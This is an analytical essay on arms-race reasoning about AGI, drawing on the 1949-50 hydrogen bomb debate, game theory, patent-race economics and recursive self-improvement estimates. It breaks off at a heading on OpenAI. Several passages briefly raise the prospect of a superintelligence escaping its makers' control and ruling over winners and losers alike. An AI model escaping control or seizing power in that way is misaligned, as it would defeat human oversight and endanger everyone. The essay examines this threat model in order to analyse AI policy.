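# Accelerating a technology for fear that a rival will have it first

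## The argument and its premises

Race reasoning is the inference that one must build a technology quickly, or join those who are building it, because a rival who has it first would eliminate or dominate everyone without it. Governments have reasoned this way about railways, navies and the hydrogen bomb. The main cases today are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person in nearly all fields. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Unlike ordinary competitors, who want the thing they are competing for, people who accept race reasoning often think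 the technology is dangerous and would prefer that nobody had it.

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion. The "I" may be a state, a company or a single engineer.

1. Someone will build the technology.
2. Whoever has it first can eliminate the rest.
3. A rival is close to having it, or is trying to get it.
4. My effort changes who has it first.
5. If I win, I am safe.

So I should speed up.

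*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper opposing racing, gives the closest published list of the argument's premises. It identifies four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would let its holder dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. The list does not include the effect of one's own effort. The paper treats the winner's safety separately, as the hope that technical research will make AI systems act as their makers intend.

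Any of the five premises can be false while the others are true, and most disputes about racing concern one of them. "Someone will build it" combines two claims, that the thing is possible and that nobody will prevent it. AGI might be decades away, or it might be possible but stay unbuilt because every capable party held back. People who argue for racing tend to leave out this last outcome without arguing against it. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, weighed three cases. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good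 deal of money to be no better off. He favoured building. He never listed the case in which neither country built, although by his own reckoning it would have left Britain as safe as two railways would, without the expense.

The claim that the first to have the technology can eliminate the rest needs a mechanism. For AGI, the supposed mechanism is economic. AI would do most of the labour, its owner's science and industry would pull ahead, and the resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority and finally a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to stop or subdue every rival. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon denies the last step, because he expects that even a state with a massive lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Americans had a similar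 dispute over the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Whether a rival is trying to build the technology is a question of fact that people sometimes get wrong. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Accelerating my own work does not change who gets the technology first if the rival will win anyway, or if I would have won without hurrying. It can even help the rival. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and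 four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind.

The AI case differs most from older ones on the premise that the winner will be safe. A hydrogen bomb does not act against its owner, but in the view of Rendall and colleagues, a superintelligence that escaped control might end up ruling both winner and loser. The premise can also fail less visibly, when the winner is not the one who reasoned that winning would be safer. For example, a government can win a race and leave its citizens with less protection against their own government than before.

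Five premises can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all hold. If each has a probability of 80 per cent and they are independent, all five hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not really independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes one's opponent more likely to race, so acting on the argument helps make one of its premises true. A defender of racing can still accept the one-in-three figure and answer that elimination is bad enough to justify racing at a much lower probability, but that answer works only if racing carries no comparable danger of its own.

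### Kinds of elimination, kinds of motive

"Elimination" covers losses of very different sizes. A state can suffer military or political defeat, a company can go bankrupt, a worker can lose her livelihood, and people can die. John Herz, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), wrote that groups living side by side without a common authority fear being "attacked, subjected, dominated, or annihilated", a list that runs from harms a group can survive to its destruction. The difference matters because a party that is hard to destroy can wait to see what a rival does before responding. Jervis thought that states can often do this because they are harder to kill than people.

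People can easily confuse a threat to a company with a threat to its staff or its country. The founders of an AI company may have good evidence that a firm without the best model will go bankrupt, but no evidence that its staff or its country would come to harm as a result. The risk of bankruptcy gives shareholders a reason to hurry, but it is a poor reason for everyone else to accept a danger to their lives.

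Fear is only one motive for wanting to be first. Another is hope of gain. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". They also cite Vice President Vance's worry that Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control, which is a political form of the fear of elimination. A third motive is altruistic. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who report this, point out that the moral case, unlike the self-interested one, depends on the claim that the world as a whole goes much better if this particular actor wins.

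One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what the actor would do if it learned that the rival had quit. Someone moved only by fear of the rival could stop. Someone after profit or power would continue, with less competition. Someone who wanted the technology in good hands could at least take more time over it.

A single actor often has all three motives, because a decisive advantage would protect it from conquest, bring it the profits and let it write the rules for everyone else. Analysts at CEPA, a think tank, describe AI companies as driven by profit, though some, at least in the United States, also profess altruism. Fear of a rival can be sincere alongside these other motives, but an actor with money at stake has a reason to voice it whether or not the evidence supports it.

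Some arguments for speed do not rest on the fear that a rival will get the technology first. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge one another's capabilities. She concludes that faster and more open development might be more stable, and her argument does not require anyone to be planning to dominate others.

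### Building, joining and protecting

Suppose a country learns that its neighbour is breeding a crop blight that spares only the neighbour's own wheat. People in that country might respond in three ways.

- **Build it.** The government finds the idea repellent, and opens a laboratory to breed such a blight first.
- **Join the builders.** A plant pathologist thinks the laboratory reckless. She takes a job there anyway, because the work will go on without her and she would rather be inside, where she might make it more careful.
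- **Speed up a second technology as protection.** A seed company rushes out a wheat that resists blight, after one season of field trials instead of five.

The government must believe that its laboratory can succeed before the neighbour's. If the pathologist only wants to be among the winners, she need not believe that she will change who is first. If she wants to make the work safer, her argument depends on her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens when she takes part and what would have happened without her. The seed company must believe that its wheat will arrive in time and will not cause comparable trouble. It must also consider how the neighbouring country will see the wheat, since a country whose fields resist a blight can release it without fear for its own crops.

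### The security dilemma

The resistant wheat is a small case of the security dilemma, in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Herz, who named the dilemma, traced it to the absence of any authority above the groups concerned. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. This can happen even if none of the groups is aggressive.

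Jervis illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep the shipping lanes open, and any fleet strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, observed that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the British tended to overlook that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to their ships.

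The dilemma is worse when people do not recognize it. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, assured a Senate committee that the NATO treaty gave no cause for fear to any nation that was not planning an attack. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's protest as proof of bad intentions, when the rival may only be frightened. But awareness of the dilemma can also mislead. British leaders of the 1930s, with the lessons of 1914 in mind, treated Hitler as the aggrieved ruler of an insecure country. The concept explains how frightened parties come to look like aggressors, but it provides no test for telling the two apart.

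Jervis's contribution was to explain when the dilemma eases. The first condition is that defence is stronger than attack, so that territory is easier to hold than to take. Extra strength on one side then adds more to that side's safety than it takes from the other's, and nobody has to respond in a hurry. What governments believe about this matters as much as what is true. Before 1914 they thought that attack had the advantage and that whoever mobilised first would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to defence.

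The dilemma eases further when rivals can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Nuclear missiles on land could serve either to retaliate or to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each superpower had to care how many the other built. Jervis argued in 1978 that missiles on submarines were no use for hunting other submarines, so in principle each side could build as many as it liked without alarming the other. But he classed the defence of cities as mainly offensive, because a country that can shield its cities from retaliation can risk striking first. Anyone who speeds up a protective technology faces the same difficulty, that protection can make attacking less risky.

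Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" if attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive and defensive postures apart, and "doubly stable" if both conditions are reversed. AI may meet both conditions for the doubly dangerous world. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. The claim that AI favours attackers is the weaker of the two. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence survives AGI, nuclear powers would keep a deterrent that Jervis considered equivalent to a strong defence.

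### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Two simple games describe how parties can end up racing when they would all prefer not to. The games differ in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: it races alone, neither side races, both race, the other side races alone. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

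The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In a technology race of this kind, each side's first choice is that neither races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is to race alone. Racing alone comes second, both racing third, and holding back alone last. Each side therefore wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

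The order of those top two outcomes determines what could stop the race. In a stag hunt, assurance would be enough, because a side with good grounds for believing that its rival is holding back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, that side would still do better by racing, so either the payoffs must change or the game must repeat. Jervis notes that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but a technology that gave one side a decisive advantage would end the repetition.

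Even in a stag hunt, cooperation is fragile when the worst outcome is elimination. Jervis says that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. The worse the consequences of holding back alone, the less doubt about the others it takes to start a race.

Whether the parties face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on their motives. If they race only out of fear, they are in a stag hunt, but a large enough prize for winning alone makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum read the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, then dispute its ranking of the outcomes. If a decisive advantage is doubtful, racing alone may be worth no more than mutual restraint, in which case racing is no longer better when the rival holds back.

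### Arms races and races to a finishing line

In an arms race, two or more parties build up weapons, each in response to what it believes the others are doing. The race may settle down, but nothing in the definition requires it to. Suppose one country adds 100 guns, and defence is strong enough for its neighbour to restore its safety with 50. The first country responds with 25 and the neighbour with 12 or 13, and the additions keep shrinking until the total levels off at about 200. If attack has the advantage and each response has to be larger than the last, the additions keep growing.

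A race ends when somebody crosses the finishing line. In the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, that line was the first landing on the Moon, and the AI Action Plan invokes the American victory as a model for AI. Arbel and Tokson reject the comparison. They argue that AI capabilities accumulate and spread, and that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival or permanently disable it, which should be called war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a defined end state (they remark that there is no "GDP race") and consider a decisive advantage the only plausible candidate.

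Much of race reasoning therefore depends on whether there is a finish line. In an open-ended arms race, second place is a disadvantage, but the laggard can still catch up. If there is a finish line, second place may be final, and the pressure is greatest just before the end. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes that losing is fatal and expects preemption, because each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to stop the other from launching first. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that any AI arms race was under way, but warned that even the perception of one could lead military competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

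## The case for building it first, and whether second place is fatal

The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is the best documented case of accelerating a technology for fear that a rival will have it first. In the autumn of 1949 President Truman's advisers wrote down their arguments for and against the bomb, and the government later published the papers. They contain much of what people now say for and against racing to AGI.

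### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, years sooner than most American officials had thought possible, according to *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (2009), a History.com article. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. According to Time's *The Atom*, he concluded from the Soviet test that the United States needed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". The super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and a bomb could hold as much of it as its carrier could lift. The Commission expected a super to be between 100 and 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

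J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the Commission's panel of scientific advisers. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member endorsed one. They objected mainly on moral grounds, because a bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles would kill vast numbers of civilians wherever it fell. Six members wrote that it "should never be produced". The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge against it, which they thought could work even without inspectors because existing instruments would probably detect a test. The advisers were not opposed to arming, and the same report recommends an intensified effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield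 and suggests that the country could produce more material for bombs.

They answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build a super anyway in two sentences, which denied that coming second would be fatal. American work on the weapon "will not prove a deterrent to them", they wrote, and if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs.

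Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked this reply in a letter to Truman, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He thought the advisers contradicted themselves by calling the super different in kind from an atomic bomb while expecting atomic bombs to be an adequate answer to it. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He also argued that second place could be fatal. An attacker could use half a dozen supers on the largest industrial areas, which would free hundreds of atomic bombs to use against the victim's air and sea bases and leave the victim with little to retaliate with. The advisers had assumed that the American stockpile would still be usable after a Soviet attack.

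McMahon shared many of their fears, including that arms races lead to war and that American cities were the most exposed to the super. But he thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets had it first, whereas if Americans did, "there exists a chance of saving ourselves". This is the strongest form of the case because it requires only that having the weapon is less dangerous than facing it without one, even if neither is safe. McMahon was also willing to give up the super in exchange for international control with inspection. He would not accept a bare promise, because the Soviets could make the tritium (another heavy form of hydrogen) for the bomb in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find.

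McMahon's case was weakest on what the Soviets were doing, because he had no direct evidence of a Soviet super programme. He mentioned German scientists in Russia who had studied suitable reactors, a Soviet physicist who specialised in low temperatures, and the fact that American and British intelligence had just been wrong by three years about the Soviet atomic bomb. He used that error as a reason to assume the worst, though it better supports being unsure about Soviet progress.

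The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the super. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the members' views on 9 November in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949). The commissioners agreed on nearly all the facts. They accepted that the Soviets could probably develop a super about as fast as the Americans could, and that the United States could be reasonably sure of keeping up with an all-out Soviet effort only if it acted vigorously at once. They also agreed that two programmes would intensify the arms race, and that by 1956 supers might add little to what American atomic bombs could destroy. Lilienthal concluded that the weapon would not make the country stronger. Gordon Dean, who dissented, wrote that to renounce it was "to grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He and Strauss wanted to hold secret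 talks with Moscow first and build the weapon if the talks failed.

Two of the commissioners disagreed about whether the country could safely hold back and change its mind later. Henry Smyth argued that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, replied in effect that a reversal during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent, and that the Kremlin would not believe the renunciation anyway. Smyth's argument holds for money and laboratories, which a government can commit later. Strauss was concerned with how a rival would interpret the change, a problem that a government could partly address by announcing in advance what would make it change course. Smyth considered such an announcement but rejected it because he did not want the threat of a super hanging over negotiations.

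Strauss based his recommendation on the general rule that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. That rule would justify building every weapon an enemy might be able to build, even one that was useless or that the enemy was not building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) judged more narrowly that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not. Newsweek made a similar argument to the public in February 1950, according to NZPA's *Hydrogen Bomb*, a news agency report. It told readers that the Soviets already had the largest army and air force in the world, and that nothing would stop them if they gained atomic supremacy too.

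Truman sided with the advocates. On 31 January 1950, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, he announced that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the super, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The New York Review of Books recounts that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

Goncharov (1996), who worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs from 1952, reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that a Soviet committee met within four days of Truman's directive to discuss how to speed up RDS-6, the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered design work on it. His dates partly support both sides of the American debate. The advocates were right that Soviet scientists were already interested. The project had a name before Truman's announcement, and in October 1945 the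 head of the secret police had sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about a superbomb. But the programme accelerated only in 1950, after the American announcement.

The United States exploded its first full-scale device, of about ten megatons, on 1 November 1952. The Soviets tested a much smaller thermonuclear bomb, of about 400 kilotons, in August 1953, and one of the more powerful two-stage type in November 1955. Goncharov judged that they had by then made up a four-year American head start. The advisers had therefore been too relaxed in doubting that the Soviets would have the weapon within ten years, and McMahon too alarmed in warning that Stalin might have it within two.

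The Soviet device of 1953 was less powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons that the United States had tested nine months earlier. Without the super, the United States would still have had a comparable weapon at first, and two years' notice before the Soviets tested something in the megaton range. This supports the advisers' view that atomic bombs would have been an adequate reply, at least until 1955. But it is weak evidence about what would have happened if the Soviets had gone on building large supers for another ten years while the Americans built none.

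American planners expected less from being first than McMahon's language implied. The National Security Council's 1950 planning paper, *NSC 68*, predicted that if the Soviets developed a thermonuclear weapon first, the risk of Soviet pressure or of an attack would greatly increase. If the United States did, it should be able to put more pressure on the Soviet Union, but only "for the time being". Nor was the lead ever secure enough for planners to relax. In 1952, with the programme well under way, the acting Secretary of Defense, William Foster, asked for the scale of the effort to be reviewed in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

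### The same case for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of it, which would compress years of progress into months and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that a lead of a year or two at that stage would give the leader a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and possibly the means to disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

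Aschenbrenner reasoned about treaties much as McMahon had about a Soviet pledge. He thought that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty would also understand what it could gain by breaking one. Breaking it would be too easy and too tempting, because a country could get ahead in months and gain a decisive advantage. Each side would also fear that the other was about to do so. In terms of the two games described earlier, he was denying that the race is a stag hunt in which assurance would be enough. He preferred that the United States first build a healthy lead and then offer other countries a deal.

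He also claimed that a lead would make the technology safer, because a country two years ahead can spend some of that time checking that its systems do what their makers want, while a country two months ahead has to take every shortcut. This answers the worry that the winner might lose control of what it has built, but only if the leader does stop to check. Foster's 1952 request for more effort shows that a leader who fears being overtaken may not feel able to pause.

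US officials have taken up parts of this reasoning. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a programme of AI for science, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Hegseth's instruction is the closest to McMahon's argument, because he acknowledged a danger in the technology and ranked it below the danger of being late. The other statements are mostly about gain and national prestige, and would make sense even if losing the race did no lasting harm.

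The Lowy Institute commentator who expects preemption thinks that Washington and Beijing are both in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it. On this view, states will race even when the probability of disaster is high, because everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. The reasoning works if disaster is unlikely, or if a government would rather have everyone die than lose its sovereignty. Otherwise, a government that expected a high chance of extinction from its own effort would have reason to hold back no matter what its rival did, since being second could hardly be worse.

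### Patent races and preemption

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem among companies, where losing means lost profits or bankruptcy. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Glenn Loury (1979) modelled several firms competing for a single invention. A firm that spends more on research can expect to succeed sooner, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that the firms spend more than would be best for society, because each ignores how its research partly duplicates the others'.

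Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and two firms, A and B, want it. Each can run a normal programme for $10 million or a crash programme for $30 million. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of winning. If only one runs a crash programme, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Firm A's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

| | Firm B runs a normal programme | Firm B runs a crash programme |
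|---|---|---|
| Firm A runs a normal programme | 40 | 10 |
| Firm A runs a crash programme | 50 | 20 |

Firm A does better with the crash programme whatever Firm B does, and Firm B is in the same position. Both therefore run crash programmes and expect 20 each, when they could have expected 40 each if neither had done so. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Customers may still gain, because the invention arrives sooner.

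Fear of elimination strengthens the incentive. In the example, spending an extra $20 million raises the firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth $30 million. If losing also bankrupts the firm and costs its owners another $100 million, the same 30 points are worth $60 million, and a much more wasteful programme would pay for itself.

The other part of the theory concerns timing. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole considered two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper with time, but whoever adopts it first earns more until the other follows. Suppose that being first is worth 60 in year five and 10 less for each year earlier, and that being second is always worth 30. Each firm would like to be first in year five. But a firm that expects its rival to move then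 will move in year four, for 50. The rival will anticipate this and move in year three, for 40. The fear of coming second keeps pushing adoption earlier until year two, when being first is worth 30, the same as being second.

Firms stop undercutting each other because second place is worth something. If it were worth nothing, a firm would still move in year one, for 20, or at once, for 10, however unready the product was. How early AI firms move therefore depends heavily on whether second place is fatal or merely disappointing. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together. Each can see the other move and respond at once, so neither gains much by moving first.

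Technology chiefs have described their own position in similar terms. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent, Alphabet, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He added that the company could find other uses for any surplus data centres. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought being too slow was the greater risk.

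Their spending is consistent with what they said. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $52 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. Some of that money paid for ordinary cloud computing, and rising customer demand would have justified part of it even without fear of rivals. Alphabet also had revenue of over $400 billion in 2025, so it could survive a good deal of waste. Underinvesting may well be riskier than overinvesting for a company that rich, but this is less obviously true for a smaller company that borrows to keep up.

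### What four years of nuclear monopoly achieved

From the summer of 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period should be a good test of whether second place is usually fatal, because the Soviet Union trailed in the most important military technology of the time and had bad relations with the United States.

The bombs helped end the war with Japan, though McMahon, who had every reason to praise them, wrote only that they had "accelerated recognition" by Japan that it could not go on. The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes repeated Soviet provocations in the early Cold War, and much of Eastern Europe came under Moscow's control in these years. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* adds the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin, both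 in 1948, and the advance of the Chinese Communists, who captured Peking in early 1949. The blockade failed mainly because the Western allies supplied the city by air. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can know whether the Soviets would otherwise have attempted one.

In May 1949 a committee of six American army, navy and air force officers concluded that the planned atomic offensive against Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because it thought nothing else could do as much damage as quickly.

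A decisive advantage should at least stop a rival from catching up, but the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This was partly because American stocks were small at first, the United States was unwilling to start a war to keep its lead, and Soviet spies copied the work. The first Soviet bomb duplicated the American design dropped on Nagasaki, as Goncharov notes. None of these facts has to hold for superintelligence. Its owner might be able to disarm a rival without a war that killed millions, and might therefore be more willing to try. But an argument that second place is fatal needs to explain why the leader would be able to eliminate its rivals and would choose to do so. The United States was not able to eliminate the Soviet Union and did not choose to.

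### How long leads last

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies have no winning country. Electricity, the car and the computer made some inventors and companies rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. He grants that nuclear weapons were an exception, because a country either has them or does not. Most military technology is more like the stealth bomber, where the country that is behind has a slightly worse aircraft. He thinks AI is like this too, so a two-year gap would mean slightly worse AI rather than none.

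One of his readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that American dominance in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. In the second, the German army depended heavily on horses while the Americans had trucks. Other readers replied that Germany had too little oil and a smaller industrial base, and would have been short of trucks no matter who led in car technology. Alexander's argument that everyone catches up eventually still needs one correction, since a country may have to fight a war before it does. But the replies also suggest that the ability to produce vehicles in quantity was what mattered in war, and a country doesn't automatically gain that ability by inventing something first.

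Leads in AI have so far been much shorter than the American lead in cars. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. After that, first place on public tests passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than about fourteen. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models of any kind by about three months.

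These figures come from released models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best system for itself could be further ahead than they show, and gaps on tests can understate differences in practical use. Even so, a competitor that is months behind and can learn from the leader's products is far from being eliminated. Anyone who concludes that second place in AI is fatal has to expect future leads to differ from past ones.

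### AI that improves AI

The usual reason for expecting this is that AI can help do AI research. If better AI speeds up that research, the leading company may pull further ahead. Alexander accepts that if this happened fast enough, it would be a true race, in which one could go to bed with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it had nuclear fusion and starships.

To see why feedback matters, imagine two labs whose AI doubles in research ability every six months, with one lab six months behind the other. The leader's AI is always twice as good. Now suppose each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, taking 6 months, then 4.5, then 3.4, and so on. After about 20 months the leader's AI has doubled six times, and the follower's, which started six months later, has doubled about three times. The leader's AI is then eight times as good, though the follower is still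 six months behind.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be. They call the threshold self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Their basic model has two quantities. One is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. The other is the capability of the AI itself. Acceleration sustains itself if

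a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher, *b* is the percentage by which they speed up when AI is 1 per cent more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The product *b* × *c* measures how strongly AI speeds up its own development. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find as a field advances. AI's effect on its own development, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference between *a* and 1.

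Cunningham and his co-authors then make rough estimates, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research and development at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since AI agents that write code became available. By their figures, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. At present that makes research about 0.6 per cent more productive, a little over half of the roughly 1 per cent needed.

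Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the data behind it are poor. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about four for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues find such self-reports hard to interpret, but the trend is clearly upward, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. Supporters of racing can fairly point out that a government that waits for proof might start too late. Still, it is hard to make an urgent case from a feedback loop that, on the best available estimate, is not yet strong enough.

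Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting lead either, because research needs more than better AI. The paper cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with better AI but too few chips may gain little from it, and a follower with more chips may catch up. Human judgement about which ideas are worth testing could also be a bottleneck. Either constraint could make an acceleration fade after it had begun.

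The gains might also be narrow. The paper distinguishes the ability to improve AI from the broader abilities that matter to an economy, and allows that AI could become very good at the first while improving much more slowly at everything else. A lab in that position would have a large lead on research tests but no obvious way to eliminate its rivals. A decisive advantage requires the lead to carry over into factories and weapons, which take time to build.

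Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would extend even to nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives several reasons to doubt this. A country planning to disarm a nuclear power in one strike could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The target could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A superintelligence might overcome each of these obstacles, but its owner would have to be nearly certain that it had overcome all of them at once. Fearon's argument seems the better one as long as AI works within limits that human defenders can understand. It is much harder to judge if the AI is far more capable than any defender.

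Alexander raises a different problem with using feedback to justify racing. If AI improves so quickly that a few months' lead becomes decisive, its makers will have almost no time to find and correct its faults, and he expects them to lose control of it. If it improves slowly enough for them to keep control, rivals will have time to catch up. Aschenbrenner's proposal for a healthy lead depends on a speed in between, at which the lead grows large but the leader can still keep control of the AI. Such speeds may exist, but nobody has shown how wide the range is or whether AI development will fall within it.

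A rival that expected to lose for good would also have a reason to act before the leader's advantage was complete. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that what political leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. A government convinced that a rival would soon be able to disarm it might attack the rival's data centres, or worse, even if it was mistaken. If the rival's lead took a year to become decisive, the government would have that year to decide whether to attack.

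## Labs founded to keep a rival from being first

A company that fears a rival's AI can compete with it, though it cannot attack data centres or sign treaties. The founders of several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, started them because they thought the technology was dangerous. They argue that AGI is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to be among those building it.

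The position requires that AGI is coming and that the founders are more careful than the people they distrust. They must stay that way once they have investors and competitors of their own. The world must also be safer with their lab than without it. This last premise is the weakest, because a new lab changes how fast the others work.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

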